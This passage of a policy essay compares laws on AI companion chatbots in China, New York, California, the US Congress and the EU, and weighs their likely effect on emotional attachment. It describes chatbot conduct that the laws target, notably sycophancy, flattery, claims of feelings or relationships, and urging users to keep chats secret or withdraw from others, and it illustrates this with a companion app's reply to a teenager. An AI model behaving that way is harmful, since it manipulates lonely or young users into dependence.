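China's rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and require a parent's consent before children under 14 use other emotional services. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. It also quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, whose diagnosis is similar to Leo's. He thinks children and older adults become attached more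 easily because AI is always available, endlessly patient and compliant.

Article 6 of China's rules, however, encourages companies to develop services that keep older people company. The government therefore seems to accept bonds with chatbots but see dependence as the problem. This fits the more modest reading of Leo's Italian sentence, but not the German translation.

The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and manner and offer "sustained emotional interaction", in Xinhua's translation. They exempt customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless these involve such interaction. The draft had covered almost any humanlike AI that interacted emotionally with people, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. In February, when only the draft existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it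 would apply only to companion apps or to virtually all chatbots. It is still arguable whether the final rules cover a general assistant that someone confides in every night. The companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's major AI platforms, suspended their AI agent features around the time the rules took effect, evidently out of caution.

The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also shut the service down, which a large company will fear much more than a fine.

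Leo could hardly endorse all of Article 8, because it also bans chatbots from producing content that goes against "socialist core values" or carries on illegal religious activities.

### New York and California

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, is much narrower. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), a system is an AI companion only if it simulates a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which gives the maker of a general assistant a good argument for exemption. Yet Kirk and colleagues found that most British adults who turned to AI for company or support used a general assistant.

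New York requires companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). They must also tell every user, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users cannot sue under the law, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

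The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) uses a different definition, based on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that businesses or customers use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. People use ChatGPT for many other purposes, so California's wording is more likely than Article 47 to cover it.

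SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must tell users they know to be minors regardless, and remind them every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Companies must publish their protocols for dealing with suicidal users and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred someone to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

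None of this limits how affectionate a chatbot can be. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill also covered chatbots that give rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encourage people to use them more. Neither provision is in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed.

In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, aimed at children. It requires chatbot developers to assess their products' risks to children annually, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). This is one of the few measures anywhere to provide the independent oversight Leo asks for in the encyclical. Its effect on children's attachment to chatbots will depend on whether the auditors check for it.

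New York then went furthest of any American state discussed here. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts customer service and research tools that cannot talk about anything else. For users under 18, it bans twelve kinds of feature, including these:

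- implying that the chatbot is human, has human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user
- presenting replies as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals
- flattery and sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before
- encouraging the user to keep the conversations secret or to withdraw from other people.

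If Marta, whose sister forgot her birthday, were 15, almost none of the companion app's reply would be allowed. "After all you did for her wedding!" uses personal information from an earlier chat. "You're right to cut her off" looks like sycophancy, and "I'll always be here for you" implies a relationship.

Adults can still use all these features, but only after the company has used an approved method to establish that they are not minors. The company may accept a user's stated age only if the user says they are under 18. The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Jim Steyer of the watchdog group Common Sense Media called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

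Yanyan Xin argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) that American laws let users decide what kind of relationship to have with AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build values into the product. This fairly describes Article 47 and SB 243 but not Article 48, under which New York now regulates how a chatbot may speak to a teenager.

### What Congress has done

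The United States has no federal law on companion chatbots, although several bills are pending. The best known is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Two months later, the full Senate had not yet voted on it.

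Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a milder bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. Curtis said that parents deserve confidence that AI tools are not "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, some of them about chatbots. These conflict with a package already passed by the House, which several senators consider "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. At the end of October Levy wrote that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, and President Donald Trump has warned the states not to regulate it either.

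The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The Commission can use what it learns to bring cases later, but the inquiry does not itself require any company to change its product.

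### Europe's general rules

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, both in force since 2 February 2025, might apply to companion chatbots. One covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The other covers AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

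Neither ban requires proof that the company meant to manipulate anyone, so both could apply to a chatbot whose affection is a by-product of training. But they apply only where significant harm has happened or is reasonably likely, and the ban on manipulation also requires that the person took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A message that keeps someone online for another minute would not qualify. A woman who gradually stops calling her friends may suffer real harm, but it would be hard to identify a decision that the chatbot distorted. Loneliness is not on the list of weaknesses, though a lawyer could try to argue that it counts as a social situation.

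The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's original timetable, that duty starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules on high-risk systems, but left the two bans and this basic disclosure duty unchanged.

The European Parliament has asked for more than present laws require. In a non-binding resolution of 26 November 2025, it called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree.

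Italy has acted under older EU privacy rules. In April 2025 its data protection authority fined Luka, the American company that makes Replika, €5 million for breaking them. The authority found that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing users' data, had not told them enough about it, and had not checked their ages. In February 2023 it had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. But the fine was for how Luka handled data, and Replika could comply with every privacy rule and still be just as affectionate.

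### Do reminders work?

The most common measure, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, also has the weakest case behind it. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, gave the reasoning in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before they develop an emotional attachment.

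Bores is right that people can know a chatbot is AI and still grow attached to it. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had signed up to talk to AI, yet they became sadder at parting from it as the weeks went by. If knowing from the start did not prevent attachment, a reminder after three hours may not either.

Most users would probably never see the later reminders, since people in the trials talked for only minutes a day. Someone who confides in a chatbot for half an hour every night could do so for years without triggering China's two-hour reminder or California's three-hour one. She would see New York's opening notice, but would probably soon stop reading it, as people do with cookie banners.

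Reminders might even do harm. In a 2026 opinion article, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that being told a companion is not human could distress people who turned to it because they felt alone. They drew on earlier research and did not test the notices that these laws require, so how often this happens is unknown. Their argument does suggest that timing matters. China's pop-up appears when a user already seems dependent, which is when the reminder is most relevant but may also be most distressing.

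More specific warnings have worked better. In the DISARM experiment, pointing out a chatbot's manipulative tactics as it used them greatly reduced its influence on people's beliefs. A companion app might similarly tell users that it is trying to keep them online. Nobody has shown that this would reduce attachment, but it would tell users something they may not know.

### Which measures could prevent attachment?

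| Method | Examples | Likely effect on attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is a machine | New York, California, China, EU | Small, since most users know |
| Breaks in use | Reminders after two hours (China) or three (California) | Small, since few sessions last so long |
| Crisis response | New York, California, China | None; it protects people who are already in danger |
| Age limits | China's ban on virtual partners for minors; GUARD Act | Large for minors if age checks work, none for adults |
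| Limits on design | China; New York from 2027 | Probably the largest |
| Audits | California's 2026 law | Depends on what auditors measure |
| Liability | Lawsuits under SB 243; penalties | Indirect, by making harmful designs expensive |

Crisis protocols may still be the most valuable measure in the table, because preventing a suicide matters more than preventing someone from growing fond of a chatbot like Replika. Leo's sentence is a poor reason to rank the protocols lower.

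Design limits have the best chance of preventing attachment because they change what the user encounters. New York's list is well chosen because it bans chatbots' claims to have feelings or relationships. It also bans sycophancy, which did harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments regardless of the chatbot's tone.

China's ban on "excessive" pandering has the same weakness as Leo's own phrase. A regulator looking for excess would probably allow the moderate friendliness that Kirk and colleagues found produced the most attachment.

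These laws also do little about chatbots' constant availability, the other half of his warning. China requires companies to offer time limits in a special mode for minors, but adults in all these places can talk to a chatbot at any hour.

The laws meet Leo's other requests unevenly. China's rules cover adults but are vague about general assistants. Article 48 covers general assistants, but it bans their affectionate features only for minors. California requires the audits. None of the companion laws described here makes companies explain to users how training on approval can produce flattery. Requiring that would be easy and much less intrusive than checking everyone's age.

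### The objections

Americans who oppose these laws often begin with free speech. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from a technology think tank in Washington, calls the bill a ban that violates free speech and takes the decision away from parents. Article 48 is open to a similar challenge because it forbids particular kinds of statement, including opinions. A state can reply that it is regulating the design of a product sold to children, and that a chatbot has no opinions to express.

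Courts have not settled which view is right. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case let most of the claims go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. But she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question in that case.

Age checks reduce privacy. A company can't identify minors without also checking adults, and someone who confides in a chatbot about her marriage may not want to show her passport first. To protect users' privacy, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must also delete the age data after the check. These are sensible safeguards,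 though users will have to trust that companies follow them.

Vagueness is a more serious problem for Article 48. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, and wondered "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Even the neutral assistant's reply to Marta, "That sounds hurtful", might count as an opinion. A cautious company could respond by making its chatbot useless to an unhappy teenager. The attorney general can issue regulations and could use them to give examples of permitted replies, which would help more than further definitions.

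Civil liberties and privacy groups have made the same complaint about the GUARD Act, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) make it about their own country's rules in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They say the definitions need work and the test of who is vulnerable is too simple, and they want regulators to consider a user's mental state as well. That would cover lonely or mentally ill adults, whom Leo doesn't mention, but companies would have to learn even more about their users to comply.

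Some opponents want lighter rules rather than none. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills and fears a patchwork that is hard to comply with and protects few children. She recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are also trying to shape the laws, seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. New York's first law exempts products "primarily designed" for productivity, while California's exempts those "used only" for it, so a productivity product that also has other uses could be exempt in New York but not in California.

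The objection that should trouble Leo most is that such rules can hurt people who lose their AI companions. After China's rules took effect, Li Linlin cried for days over losing her AI boyfriend, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Other users described an "emotional void" in Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Zhang argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (2026) that policymakers should also find ways to support people looking for comfort.

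Their grief doesn't prove that the rules are wrong, since people who give up any dependence may suffer at first, and users also mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it for its own reasons. But a rule that ends existing relationships overnight hurts the people it is meant to protect. China requires companies to give advance notice of a service's closure if they can, but notice does little for someone with nobody else to talk to. Governments could instead apply design limits to new users first and give existing users more time, with human help available. Article 48 avoids the problem for adults who pass an age check, but a lonely 16-year-old in New York may find on New Year's Day that her chatbot no longer remembers the troubles she told it about.

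### Enforcement so far

The best-known cases rely on older laws rather than the new companion rules. Italy used data protection law against Luka, and Garcia relied on product liability and similar claims. According to Levy, eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. The courts have yet to decide those allegations.

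Older laws cover adults and general assistants without a new definition of "companion", but they mostly work after the harm is done. With a ban on flattering minors, developers know what to change before release, whereas they may wait years for a deception lawsuit to clarify what the law requires.

### Has any of this come from the Pope?

SB 243, both New York articles and China's measures do not mention Leo. SB 243, the GUARD Act, China's draft and New York's first law all came before his January message, so it could not have been their original inspiration. On 27 January 2026, three days after he published the message, New York senators introduced the bill that became Article 48, which left very little time to write it in response. They later amended the bill twice, so his warning could have influenced the changes, but there is no evidence that it did. Hochul presented the law as building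 on the state's earlier restrictions on addictive social media feeds.

Lawmakers who shared his concern had been acting on it before he published his warning. A legislator may well have quoted him in a speech or a hearing, but that would not show that he had changed anyone's vote.

Stefano Valente, an Italian doctor and independent researcher, argues in *Two Magnificences* that Leo's encyclical strengthens the case for treating AI companions used mainly by minors as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. He drafted the post with the help of AI and published it on Futurium, a forum that the European Commission hosts. The proposal is his own, and the Commission does not endorse it by hosting it.
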